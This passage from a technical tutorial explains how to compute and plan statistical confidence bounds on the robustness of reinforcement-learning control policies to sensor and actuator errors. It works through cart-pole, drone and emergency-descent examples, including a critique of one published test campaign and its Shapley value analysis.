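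A poor statement of the same result would be "The policy is 100% robust to sensor errors of up to 2 degrees." It doesn't specify whether the 2 degrees is a constant offset or a limit on noise that changes with each reading. The 100% is the success rate observed in 50 episodes, which can only guarantee a lower rate. The statement also doesn't identify the network, so a reader might apply the result to a retrained copy.

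### Exact limits for success rates

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate under the stated perturbations. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all $n$ succeed is $p^n$. The 95% lower limit $L$ is the success rate at which such a perfect result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$L^n = 0.05, \qquad L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all $n$ test episodes succeed, the 95% lower confidence limit $L$ on the success rate is 94.2% for 50 episodes, 95% for 59, 99% for 299 and 99.7% for 1,000. A policy with a true success rate below $L$ would succeed in every episode less than 5% of the time. The corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$. The 20 successful drone flights in light wind described earlier therefore support a lower limit of only 86.1%.

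The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If testers used the procedure to compute a lower limit for each of many policies, at most 5% of the limits would be higher than that policy's true success rate.

If $k$ episodes fail, the tester finds the success rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}(1-L)^{j}L^{\,n-j} = 0.05.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which statistical software computes as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $n-k$ and $k+1$. For the nominal cart-pole condition in the previous section, with 2 failures in 100 episodes, the limit is 93.8%.

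The more familiar method subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the observed success rate, but it is unreliable when that rate is near 100%. If no episode fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the lower limit is 100% even after five episodes. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper–Pearson as a safe default because its stated confidence holds for any number of episodes and any true success rate.

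The formula assumes independent episodes. Repeated seeds violate that assumption, and so does a Latin hypercube sample, because its points depend on one another.

### How many episodes to plan

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest episodes, but it often rejects good policies. The table shows how many episodes a tester needs to establish a success rate of at least 95%. The figures for 90% confidence come from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

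| Failures allowed | Episodes, 90% confidence | Episodes, 95% confidence | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 99% passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 77 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 93% |
| 5 | 184 | 208 | 98% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. Suppose the tester plans 59 episodes but extends the test to 93 after seeing one failure. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 95% passes at the first stage 4.8% of the time and at the second another 2.6% of the time, so the error rate is about 7.5% instead of 5%. More extensions would raise it further.

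GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early on a hopeless policy does no harm, but stopping as soon as the limit looks good enough causes the problem just described. Testers who want to check results as they come in need a sequential method, which allows repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for comparing robot policies, and it also handles scores other than success and failure.

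### Nine noise settings and one acceptance rule

GS and colleagues applied exact limits to frozen policies on three simulated tasks from a safety benchmark. They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. An episode failed if the robot did not complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeded 100. Both criteria are needed because a robot could stay safe by stopping immediately, or always reach its goal by breaking the safety rules.

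A noise setting qualified if the upper limit on the failure rate was at most 5%. The upper limits are for the best policy on a task where a simple robot must reach a goal. The noise is Gaussian, and its level is expressed as a fraction of each signal's range.

| Observation noise | No action noise | Action noise 0.05 | Action noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 40.0% | 40.8% | 40.7% |
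| 0.10 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 69.2% |

Three of the nine settings qualify, all without observation noise. The policy may tolerate a little observation noise, but there were no tests between 0 and 0.05. GS and colleagues call the qualifying settings a certified region, although the statistics apply only to the settings themselves. Treating the space between them as safe also requires assuming that performance changes smoothly there.

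The limit can also rule out a policy whose observed failure rate looks acceptable. In a simulated car task, one policy failed in 4.6% of undisturbed episodes. Its upper limit was 5.1%, so it did not qualify even after 10,000 episodes.

The units of a perturbation can also change the conclusion. On the goal task, an attack on the observations with a limit of 0.06 left the same policy's failure rate at about 3%, while Gaussian noise of 0.05 raised it to 39%. The attack's limit may apply to raw sensor values instead of fractions of their range, which would make the attack much smaller than 6% of the range. A bound should therefore give the size of each perturbation in physical units.

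### Limits for continuous responses

GS and colleagues also calculated lower limits for the average reward. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the number of episodes and the smallest and largest possible values, $a$ and $b$. With error probability $\delta$, the true average is at least

$$\bar{x} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

On the goal task, the average reward was 21.7 and the lower limit was −278. The limit is valid but useless because it is 300 points below the average, a gap that implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000 points. The method gives a tighter limit when the range is narrow. For example, a cart-pole return lies between 0 and 500, so with 1,000 episodes the 95% limit is about 19 steps below the observed average.

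An average can hide bad episodes. Tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks introduced in the 1940s, instead cover a stated share of episodes and need no assumption about the distribution. For example, if the pole's largest peak lean across 59 independent episodes is 8.3 degrees, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the peak lean stays at or below 8.3 degrees in at least 95% of episodes.

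The reasoning is the same as for success rates. Let $q$ be the true 95th percentile of peak lean. The largest of $n$ values is below $q$ only if every value is, which has a probability of at most $0.95^n$, or 4.8% for 59 episodes. The largest of 59 values is therefore an upper limit on $q$ with 95% confidence. If one extreme episode would make this limit too loose, the tester can plan 93 episodes and use the second-largest value. Neither limit bounds how far the pole leans in the remaining 5% of episodes.

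To make statements about many thresholds at once, the tester can put a band around the whole observed distribution. Let $F_n(x)$ be the observed share of episodes with a response of at most $x$, and $F(x)$ the true share. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, that

$$|F_n(x)-F(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

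With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the band extends 0.043 on each side. If the peak lean was at most 8 degrees in 97% of episodes, the true share is at least 92.7%. The tester may pick the 8 degrees after seeing the results, because the band holds at every threshold. For a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial limit would be about 96%, which is about three percentage points higher.

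The band is poorly suited to bounding rare failures. Even if all 1,000 episodes stay below a threshold, the band guarantees only that 95.7% of episodes will do so, compared with 99.7% from the binomial limit. Narrowing the band to 0.01 on each side would require more than 18,000 episodes.

### Finding the largest acceptable perturbation

Engineers often want to know how much noise the policy can take before its success rate falls below a required value $T$. One approach is to fit a dose-response curve, which relates the success rate to the size $x$ of the perturbation. With the logistic model from the previous section, where $\beta_0$ is the constant and $\beta_1$ the coefficient of $x$, the fitted curve crosses $T$ at

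$$x^* = \frac{\ln\frac{T}{1-T}-\beta_0}{\beta_1}.$$

Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes at each of five noise levels, with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, and the fit gives $\beta_0 = 6$ and $\beta_1 = -1.5$. For $T = 95$%, the threshold is 2.04 degrees, with a standard error of about 0.19 degrees calculated from the uncertainty of the two coefficients. The one-sided 95% lower limit is therefore $2.04 - 1.645 \times 0.19$, or about 1.7 degrees, and the stated bound should use this figure.

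The calculation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The threshold lies near 2 degrees, but about 87% of the statistical weight comes from the two highest levels, where the policy fails often. If the policy fails abruptly, the fitted threshold can be badly wrong. Running a new batch of episodes at 1.7 degrees would check the result directly.

Testing the levels in a fixed order avoids the need to fit a curve. The tester starts with the mildest level and moves to the next only if the 95% lower confidence limit on the policy's performance is at least $T$. The test ends at the first failure, and the result is the last level passed. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing several levels, because approving any inadequate level requires wrongly passing the first inadequate one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. For offsets, the policy must pass a test in both directions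 at each level.

The test at each noise level should allow some failures. A policy with a true success rate of 99% at all five levels has only a 5% chance of completing 59 episodes without failure at every level. If each test instead runs 208 episodes and allows up to five failures, the policy has a 91% chance of passing all five tests.

Running all five levels and picking the largest one that passed requires a correction for multiple testing. If the true success rate is 95% at every level, each level has a 4.8% chance of producing 59 successes in a row, and the chance that at least one does is 22%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of levels, which leaves 1% for each. Each level then needs 90 failure-free episodes instead of 59 to satisfy $0.95^n \le 0.01$.

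Another solution is to pick a level from one set of episodes and test it on a new set. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses fresh scenarios to decide how little communication a team of robots needs. The study runs each candidate and a fully informed reference policy on the same scenarios, then calculates exact limits for how often only the candidate succeeds and how often only the reference does. A candidate qualifies if, after a correction for the number of candidates, it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference. A sensitivity test can use the same calculation to bound the loss from a perturbation, with the undisturbed policy as the reference and the same seeds in both conditions.

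### An average over the range or a guarantee at every point

The 94.2% cart-pole bound at the start of this section applies to the average success rate over offsets drawn at random between −2 and +2 degrees, not to the success rate at each offset. Suppose the policy always fails at offsets above 1.95 degrees and never fails otherwise. Those offsets make up 1.25% of the range, so the average success rate is 98.75%, and 59 random episodes have a 48% chance of including no failures. But the policy would fail every time for a customer whose sensor reads 1.97 degrees too high.

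Random sampling supports only the statement about the average. Zhang and colleagues' definition of tolerance requires a guarantee at every point, which means covering infinitely many offsets. A tester can get closer to this by assuming, for instance, that performance is never worse at a smaller offset than at a larger one in the same direction. Tests at −2 and +2 degrees would then cover the whole range. Neural policies may not behave this way, so some offsets in between are worth testing too.

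For a fleet of machines, the tester can also bound the success rates of individual units. The tester draws 72 offsets at random and runs 76 episodes at each, for 5,472 episodes. If every episode succeeds, the tester can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of units have a success rate of at least 90%. Half of the permitted 5% error covers the choice of offsets, and the tester divides the other half among the confidence limits for the 72 offsets.

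Averaging test results can hide a failed setting even when each setting has its own tests. In *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues attacked a policy for a simulated four-legged robot at nine settings. At two of them, the upper limit on the failure rate was above the permitted 5%, but a later summary table reports the average of the nine limits, 3.2%, and lists the policy as passing.

### Certified bounds against any error within a budget

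A certified bound covers every perturbation up to a given size, including the most damaging one. Policy smoothing is one way to obtain such a bound for observation errors. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe the calculation:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before it reaches the policy. The policy together with this noise is the smoothed policy.
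2. Run many episodes and calculate a lower limit $\underline{P}$ on the probability that the return is at least some value $C$.
3. Set a budget $\tau$ for the adversary's errors $\delta_t$ over the whole episode, so that $\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2} \le \tau$.
4. The probability of a return of at least $C$ under any such attack is then at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{P})-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

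where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. To bound the expected return, the calculation repeats this for many values of $C$, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, and adds up the results.

A persistent error uses up the budget quickly because the budget covers the whole episode. A constant offset $b$ over $T$ steps uses $b\sqrt{T}$. If a cart-pole policy has smoothing noise of 1 degree on the angle reading and succeeds in all 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, $\underline{P}$ is 99.7%.

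| Budget (degrees) | Guaranteed success rate | Largest constant offset (degrees) | Largest two-step impulse (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 77.3% | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 40.1% | 0.13 | 2.12 |

The guarantee is useful for brief glitches but far too weak for an ordinary sensor tolerance. An offset of 2 degrees uses up about 45 degrees of budget, so a 96% guarantee would need smoothing noise of about 45 degrees on a pole that may lean by only 12 degrees. Wang and colleagues report the same general difficulty, with the certified return dropping rapidly to zero as the budget grows. Their training method achieves up to twice the certified return of earlier methods, but they developed it for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

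The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed policy, which can perform much worse than the original. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ reduced the success rate without any attack to about 65%. The study therefore deploys the policies without smoothing and uses the certificates only to check how smoothly the policies respond to small changes. An engineer who does the same cannot quote the certified figure for the deployed policy.

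Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review several other methods, which certify different things, in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. CROP, from 2022, can certify a single decision. It averages the policy's estimated value of each action over noisy observations, and the gap between the best two actions determines how large an observation error can be before the choice might change. But a policy can keep its first action and still fail later, so CROP also has two methods that bound the total reward. One samples noisy episodes, and the other searches through the action changes that an attack could cause. ReCePS, a later method, also bounds the total reward and allows other measures of attack size.

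Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to users who dislike variable returns. They replace the expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R), \qquad \beta<0,$$

which subtracts a penalty for variance. On cart-pole, a lunar lander and a machine replacement problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, but too much caution lowered them again. The derivation assumes that the perturbation enters only at the first state. For policy smoothing, earlier work proved that an attack spread over the episode reduces to this case, whereas Li and colleagues adopt it as an assumption. Their bound therefore gives weaker support for claims about an offset that lasts throughout the episode.

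All of these certificates apply only to observations, so they do not cover a weak motor or a heavier payload. The ones based on sampled episodes also depend on the simulator and on the distribution of starting states. For tolerance errors of realistic size, a sampled bound is usually more informative, while a certificate suits small errors whose pattern the tester cannot predict.

### Simulator error

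A million simulated episodes can give a very narrow confidence interval for the simulator's success rate, but the real machine's success rate may be different. On the research catamaran described earlier, a payload 10 centimetres off-centre raised energy use by 9% in simulation and by 25% on the water. A bound of "at most 10% more energy" based on the simulation would have been wrong on the water.

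Suppose a team runs each condition in the simulator and on hardware, with matching starting positions. The hardware's success rate is then at least

$$p_{\text{hardware}} \ge p_{\text{simulator}} - \Pr(\text{simulator succeeds, hardware fails}).$$

If no such mismatch occurs in 15 pairs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 18.1%. Even a perfect simulated result would then support a lower bound of only 81.9% on the hardware success rate, the same bound that 15 successful hardware trials give without the simulator. More simulation can't raise this bound, but it can show which few conditions to test on hardware.

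A team can also treat uncertain simulator parameters as factors in the test. If measurements put the drag within 20% of the configured value, the tester varies it over that range and includes the range in the bound. This covers only errors in parameters the simulator already has, so it would have missed the catamaran's limit on how fast motor commands could change, which the first simulator did not include. When reporting a bound from simulation, the team should therefore name the simulator version and list the effects it compared with hardware.

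### Writing requirements for sensors and actuators

Once the tester knows the largest acceptable perturbation, the engineer can turn it into a limit for a component. Suppose the fixed-order test of a cart-pole policy passes constant angle offsets of up to 1.5 degrees in both directions. The limit applies to the total offset, which may have several causes:

| Source of offset | Limit (degrees) |
|---|---|
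| Sensor mounting | 0.4 |
| Calibration | 0.5 |
| Temperature drift | 0.3 |
| Reserve | 0.3 |

The first three limits add up to 1.2 degrees, so a unit that meets all of them stays within the tested range even if every error has the same sign. Engineers sometimes combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.71 degrees here. That figure describes a typical combination, but individual units can exceed it. If the supplier's measurement is uncertain by 0.1 degrees, a sensor with a calibration limit of 0.5 degrees should pass inspection only if its measured error is 0.4 degrees or less.

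The requirement has to specify how the error behaves over time, as the test did. "Standard deviation below 0.5 degrees" is incomplete if the test used fresh noise at every step, because slowly drifting noise of the same size can do much more harm. For a dropout, the engineer converts steps into time, so if the policy recovers from five missing readings at 50 steps per second, readings may be missing for at most 0.1 seconds.

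Limits found by testing one component at a time may not hold when the components are combined. In the invented cart-pole data from the previous section, the policy succeeded in 94% of episodes with action noise and 92% with observation noise, but in only 70% with both. A team that required 90% and approved each component separately would build a machine that fails the requirement. Similarly, the goal-reaching policy tested by GS and colleagues tolerates action noise of 10% of the motor's range, but only with perfect observations, so the result can't yet serve as a motor requirement for a machine with a real sensor.

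The final test should therefore set all components to their proposed limits at once. If the policy fails, the team can tighten whichever limit is cheapest to tighten and repeat the test. For example, a better angle sensor may cost less than a more precise motor. The team could also retrain the policy or filter the sensor signal, but either change alters the control loop, so the existing bound and the component limits derived from it would no longer apply.

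## A complete test campaign on an emergency-descent controller

Raz and colleagues tested one aerospace policy in all three channels, compared it with an optimal trajectory, and then tried to explain its choices. They reported the results in their 2022 conference paper, and slides from 2021 and 2022 add some detail. A journal article, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2024.

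### The vehicle and its policy

A passenger vehicle without engine thrust is flying level at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km per second when an emergency forces it to descend. It has to reach 3 km and level out in the shortest possible time. The only control is the angle of attack $\alpha$, the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air. The main equations of motion are

$$\dot h = v\sin\gamma, \qquad \dot v = -\frac{D(\alpha)}{m}-\frac{\mu\sin\gamma}{(h+R)^2},$$

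$$\dot\gamma = \frac{L(\alpha)}{mv}+\left(\frac{v}{h+R}-\frac{\mu}{v(h+R)^2}\right)\cos\gamma.$$

Here $h$ is the altitude, $v$ the speed and $\gamma$ the flight-path angle, which is zero in level flight and negative in a dive. $L$ and $D$ are lift and drag, $m$ is the mass, $R$ is the Earth's radius and $\mu$ is its gravitational parameter. A command affects the altitude only indirectly, by changing the lift, which gradually turns the flight path and so changes the rate of descent. A wrong command near the end therefore leaves little time for a correction.

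Once per second, the policy reads the time, altitude, speed and flight-path angle, and picks one of 11 angles of attack between −20 and +20 degrees. An episode lasts at most 50 seconds. Each second costs the policy $\bar h$, the share of the descent still to go. A successful flight ends with a reward of

$$80\left(1-\frac{t}{50}\right)+20\left(1-\frac{|\gamma|}{5^\circ}\right),$$

so a vehicle that is perfectly level after 35.5 seconds earns 43.2 points at the end. After a failure, the final reward is $-100\bar h+16(1-t/50)+4(1-|\gamma|/5^\circ)$, which is lowest for a vehicle that is still high up.

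Raz and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 500,000 episodes. They drew the starting conditions from normal distributions centered on the nominal values, with standard deviations of 5 km for altitude, 0.5 km per second for speed and 2.5 degrees for flight-path angle.

From the nominal start, the policy completed the descent in 35.5 seconds, 31% longer than the optimal solution's 27.1 seconds. An optimal-control program computed that solution from the equations of motion. It holds the angle of attack at −20 degrees for more than half of the flight, then raises it to +20 degrees to level out. The policy began with milder commands. It could have started with the same steep dive, since −20 degrees is in its limited set of angles, although Raz and colleagues suggest in their 2021 slides that the limited set may explain the difference.

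### Six test cases

The team then froze the policy and ran six groups of tests.

| Test | Perturbation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting altitude, speed or flight-path angle varied singly, by up to ±40% | at ±30%, failures only from high altitudes |
| 2 | starting conditions drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, 50 flights per result | full success up to 5% variation in altitude, 10% in flight-path angle and 20% in speed |
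| 3 | command replaced by a constant for 5 seconds | harmless before 20 seconds, failure after 25 seconds |
| 4 | random error in the command | no effect on success at ±2 degrees, a failure at ±4 degrees after 1,000 runs |
| 5 | altitude reading replaced by a false value for 10 seconds | no noticeable effect in the first 20 seconds if the impulse was less than twice the observed altitude, failure between 20 and 40 seconds |
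| 6 | random errors of 0.5 to 3 times the observed altitude, for 5 seconds at random times | at least one failure, no rate given |

The percentages for flight-path angle are ambiguous because the nominal angle is zero. They may be percentages of 20 degrees. The distribution for the second test has standard deviations of 8 km, 0.8 km per second and 5.33 degrees. The first two are 26.7% of the nominal altitude and speed, and 5.33 degrees is 26.7% of 20 degrees. If the team scaled the angle this way, the 10% limit means 2 degrees. This is an inference, and an engineer would need to confirm the value in degrees before writing a requirement from it.

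It is also unclear whether "5% variation" is a hard limit or a standard deviation, and whether the other two starting conditions stayed nominal. These ambiguities could explain why the speed results seem to conflict. The vehicle still reached its target when speed alone varied by 30%, but in the second test full success ended at 20%. Several changes may have acted together in the second test, or its larger sample may have included a rarer failure.

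### Failures from high starting altitudes

The altitude limit is narrow compared with the training range. A 5% variation is 1.5 km, which gives a band from 28.5 to 31.5 km. Starting altitudes in training had a standard deviation of 5 km, so about 76% of training flights started outside that band. The policy therefore failed from some altitudes that were common in training.

Some of the failures from very high starts may have been unavoidable. In the nominal flight, the policy descended 27 km in 35.5 seconds, an average of 0.76 km per second. At that rate it could descend 38 km within the 50-second limit, so a start above 41 km would run out of time. The actual altitude limit may be lower because the air at 39 km is only about a quarter as dense as at 30 km, which gives the vehicle less lift to turn into a dive.

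The time limit is a less convincing explanation for failures closer to the nominal start, because from 33 km the same average rate would bring the vehicle down in about 40 seconds. Computing the optimal trajectory for each failed start would show whether the policy failed or the task was impossible, but Raz and colleagues report an optimal solution only for the nominal start.

### Early and late errors

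In the third test, an impulse overrode the policy's command for five seconds. The vehicle recovered if the impulse began in the first 20 seconds and failed if it began after 25 seconds. The published results do not cover impulses that began between 20 and 25 seconds, so the limit could lie anywhere in that interval. The 2021 slides also restrict the harmless cases to "moderate" impulses, without defining the term.

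Raz and colleagues point out that the policy changes its commands often after 20 seconds, which may make late disturbances more damaging. Late disturbances may also do more damage because the vehicle has less height left in which to recover. At the average rate of descent, it loses 3.8 km in five seconds, which is more than the target altitude. If every flight started from 30 km, these tests cannot separate the two explanations, because elapsed time and lost height rise together.

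The random command errors in the fourth test represent a flight-control system that does not deliver exactly the angle the policy requested. If the error was uniform and independent at each command, its average over a 35-second flight had a standard deviation of 0.39 degrees, even at the ±4-degree level. The result at ±2 degrees therefore does not show that the policy would tolerate a constant error of the same size.

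The two tests of altitude readings showed that the policy could receive a badly wrong altitude for ten seconds early in the flight and still land on target, even though it was very sensitive to the true starting altitude. As described earlier, a false reading changes only the policy's input, while a different start moves the vehicle itself. Raz and colleagues attribute the difference in sensitivity to this distinction, which probably accounts for much of it.

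Duration and timing matter more than the mismatch they also mention between the observed altitude and the reward, because a frozen policy does not use the reward. The policy can correct its course once a ten-second error ends, whereas starting 3 km too high adds 3 km to the whole descent. Late false readings also did harm, since a ten-second error between 20 and 40 seconds caused the mission to fail.

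The team plans to put such disturbances directly into the vehicle's dynamics in future tests. Those disturbances would no longer represent a faulty altimeter, so the tests would measure something different. The existing tests leave out errors in the speed, time and flight-path readings, so they cannot show whether altitude is the most critical of the four.

### What 50 successes and 1,000 runs support

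If all 50 flights in a group succeed, the exact binomial lower limit on the success rate is 94.2% at 95% confidence, although this is only an approximation for a Latin hypercube sample. For 95% confidence that the limits for altitude, speed and flight-path angle are all correct, the figure drops to 92.1%. That allows nearly 8 failures in 100 emergencies, which is weak evidence of safety for a passenger vehicle.

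Raz and colleagues tested command errors much more strictly than starting conditions. They report that the failure at ±4 degrees occurred "after 1000 different runs" and conclude that the tolerance lies within ±4 degrees. It is unclear whether this was the only failure. If it was the only one in about 1,000 runs, the data support a success rate above 99.5%. The evidence for the policy would then be stronger at ±4 degrees, which the team rejected, than at the starting conditions it accepted.

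A policy with a true success rate of 99.8% has a 90% chance of completing 50 flights without a failure, but only a 14% chance of completing 1,000. If the test allows no failures, the same policy will therefore probably pass with 50 flights and fail with 1,000. If the testers continue until a flight fails, every imperfect policy eventually fails the test.

The comparison between ±2 and ±4 degrees is also weak. Raz and colleagues do not give the number of runs at ±2 degrees. Even if it was 1,000, the difference between zero failures and one would not show that the smaller error is safer. To set a tolerance, they would have needed a required success rate and the same number of runs at both levels.

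The definition of success should also cover the whole task. For the nominal flight, the team required an altitude of 3 km or less and a flight-path angle within 5 degrees of level. For the perturbed tests, they mostly reported whether the vehicle reached its target altitude. A vehicle that passes 3 km in a steep dive has not completed the emergency descent.

Raz and colleagues propose analysis of variance and hypothesis tests in their method but report neither. They perturbed starting conditions, commands and readings in separate test cases, so the results contain no estimate of how these perturbations interact. For example, a vehicle that starts slightly high might tolerate command noise less well, or it might have more height in which to recover from an impulse.

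### What the Shapley values add

Robustness tests show when a policy fails but not which readings drive its choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a field that aims to explain a trained agent's actions. Raz and colleagues used SHAP, a software package that calculates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, SHAP divides the difference between the policy's output and its average output among the policy's four readings.

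The Shapley value of reading $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big),$$

where $F$ is the set of all readings and $v(C)$ is the output when the policy knows only the readings in $C$. The formula averages the change that reading $i$ makes over every order in which the readings could become known.

As an invented example with two readings, altitude and speed, suppose the command is 0 degrees when neither is known, 6 degrees with altitude alone, 2 degrees with speed alone and 10 degrees with both. Altitude adds 6 degrees if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 7. Speed adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full change of 10 degrees.

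Raz and colleagues recorded about 39,000 data points from 1,000 flights. They used 999 flights as background data and explained the choices in one successful flight. Altitude ranked first, followed by speed, time and flight-path angle. They also published the values on either side of three changes in the command. The last column of this table is the sum of the published values.

| Data point | Command (degrees) | Altitude | Speed | Time and flight-path angle | Sum |
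|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | −8 | 1.28 | 3.67 | 0.62 | 5.58 |
| 30 | −10 | 1.87 | 3.45 | 0.26 | 5.58 |
| 33 | −10 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.31 | 5.58 |
| 34 | 0 | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 5.58 |
| 41 | 0 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 5.58 |
| 42 | +20 | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 5.58 |

Raz and colleagues read the table as evidence that speed supported the change from −8 to −10 degrees, while altitude supported the later moves to higher angles. But the Shapley values have the same sum at all six points, which casts doubt on this reading. Shapley values add up to the output minus a fixed average, so the output must also have been the same at all six points. The commands in the table range from −10 to +20 degrees, so the package must have computed the values for some other output.

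A scaling error is one possible cause. The team rescaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 for this analysis, and a policy that takes inputs in metres and seconds might return the same output for all of them. The analysed policy may also differ from the tested one. Eleven evenly spaced angles between −20 and +20 are 4 degrees apart, so they don't include −10. *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals* (Raz and Miller, 2022) reprints the table and describes steps of 2 degrees, which would include −10. Altitude may still be the most influential reading, but confirming this would require repeating the calculation.

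Even correct Shapley values would describe what influences the policy's decisions, which can differ from what influences its performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a driver at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. If the driver turns left only because of a road sign, the sign receives a large Shapley value for the decision but contributes nothing to performance, because the trip would have been just as short without it.

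Beechey and colleagues therefore also calculate Shapley values for the expected return. They hide some of the readings, let the agent act on the rest, and measure how the return changes. In a simulated taxi task, giving the agent the passenger's destination before the pick-up reduced its performance, because an agent given the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive the wrong way. The examples were small enough to calculate the values exactly, and the largest had about 175,000 states. A continuous descent would require estimating the values from many simulated flights.

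Correlated readings cause another difficulty. SHAP fills in hidden readings as if they were independent, but altitude, speed and time change together during a descent, so the package may evaluate the policy at 30 km with the speed and time of a vehicle about to level out. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) prefer to fill in values that fit the known readings, but they explain that a reading the policy ignores can then receive credit because it correlates with one the policy uses. A tester looking for unused sensors may therefore prefer to treat the readings as independent.

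Shapley values are most useful for deciding what to perturb next. If altitude has a large Shapley value, a false altitude reading should change the commands, but this does not imply that a vehicle starting at a higher altitude will fail, although Raz and colleagues link the two findings. A tester could check the effect of false readings by comparing equally severe errors in all four inputs. Raz and Miller propose a related test, removing the most important input or keeping only the least important one. Since the network still needs four numbers, the tester could replace the altitude reading with its nominal value at each time and count how many flights still succeed.

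### A redesigned campaign

A new campaign could separate command noise, impulse onset and starting altitude by varying them in a single factorial plan:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Starting altitude | 27, 30 and 33 km |
| Command noise, drawn afresh each second | none, ±2 degrees, ±4 degrees |
| Five-second command impulse | none, or a constant −20 or +20 degrees starting at 10, 19, 22 or 25 seconds |

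The two impulse directions and four onset times combine into eight impulse settings, and the setting without an impulse makes nine. The full plan therefore has $3\times3\times9=81$ conditions. At 100 flights per condition, the campaign has 8,100 episodes.

The starting speed and flight-path angle should vary slightly between flights, for example within 0.3 km per second and 1 degree, so that the 100 flights in a condition without noise are not identical. Each condition gets new random draws.

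Varying the starting altitude helps separate the effect of elapsed time from that of remaining height. After 25 seconds, a vehicle that starts at 33 km should still be higher than one that starts at 30 km. If it then recovers from an impulse that is fatal to the lower-starting one, remaining height probably matters more than elapsed time. In the analysis, this would appear as an interaction between starting altitude and onset. The 22-second impulse covers the gap in the original results. The early and late impulses test the dive and the levelling-out separately, much as Senczyszyn and colleagues divide a drone mission into phases.

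Each noise level would occur in 2,700 flights. At a success rate near 80%, the difference in success rate between two noise levels would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. But if late impulses cause every flight to fail, those conditions cannot show whether noise affects success. The tester should therefore also record the flight-path angle at 3 km and, for flights that never reach 3 km, the altitude at 50 seconds. For failed flights, the tester can run the optimal-control program from the vehicle's state at the end of the impulse to determine whether recovery was still possible.

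Six more conditions would cover errors that last for the whole flight. Four of them add a constant error to every command (−4, −2, +2 or +4 degrees), for comparison with fresh noise of the same size. The other two start at 30 km, one with an altitude reading that is always 3 km too high and the other with a reading that is always 3 km too low. Flights with a false first reading of 33 km can be compared with flights that really start at 33 km, where the policy receives the same first reading but has further to descend. At 100 flights per condition, the six conditions add 600 flights.

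The last stage tests the proposed command tolerance on new flights. Suppose the customer requires 99% success with 95% confidence, with starting altitudes drawn between 28.5 and 31.5 km and no impulses. A policy demonstrates this if it fails no more than five of 1,049 flights. A policy with a true success rate of 99.8% would pass about 98% of the time. The tester runs this test at ±2 degrees and continues to ±4 degrees only if the policy passes.

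| Stage | Conditions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial plan | 81 | 8,100 |
| Constant errors | 6 | 600 |
| Confirmation at ±2 and ±4 degrees | 2 | up to 2,098 |
| Total | 89 | up to 10,798 |

The whole campaign would take about 2% as many episodes as training did. Both noise levels would have to meet the same required success rate, so a single failure at ±4 degrees would no longer decide the result. If the policy passed only at ±2 degrees, the supplier of the flight-control system would have to keep random command errors within that limit. The constant-error results would show whether a persistent offset needs a tighter limit.
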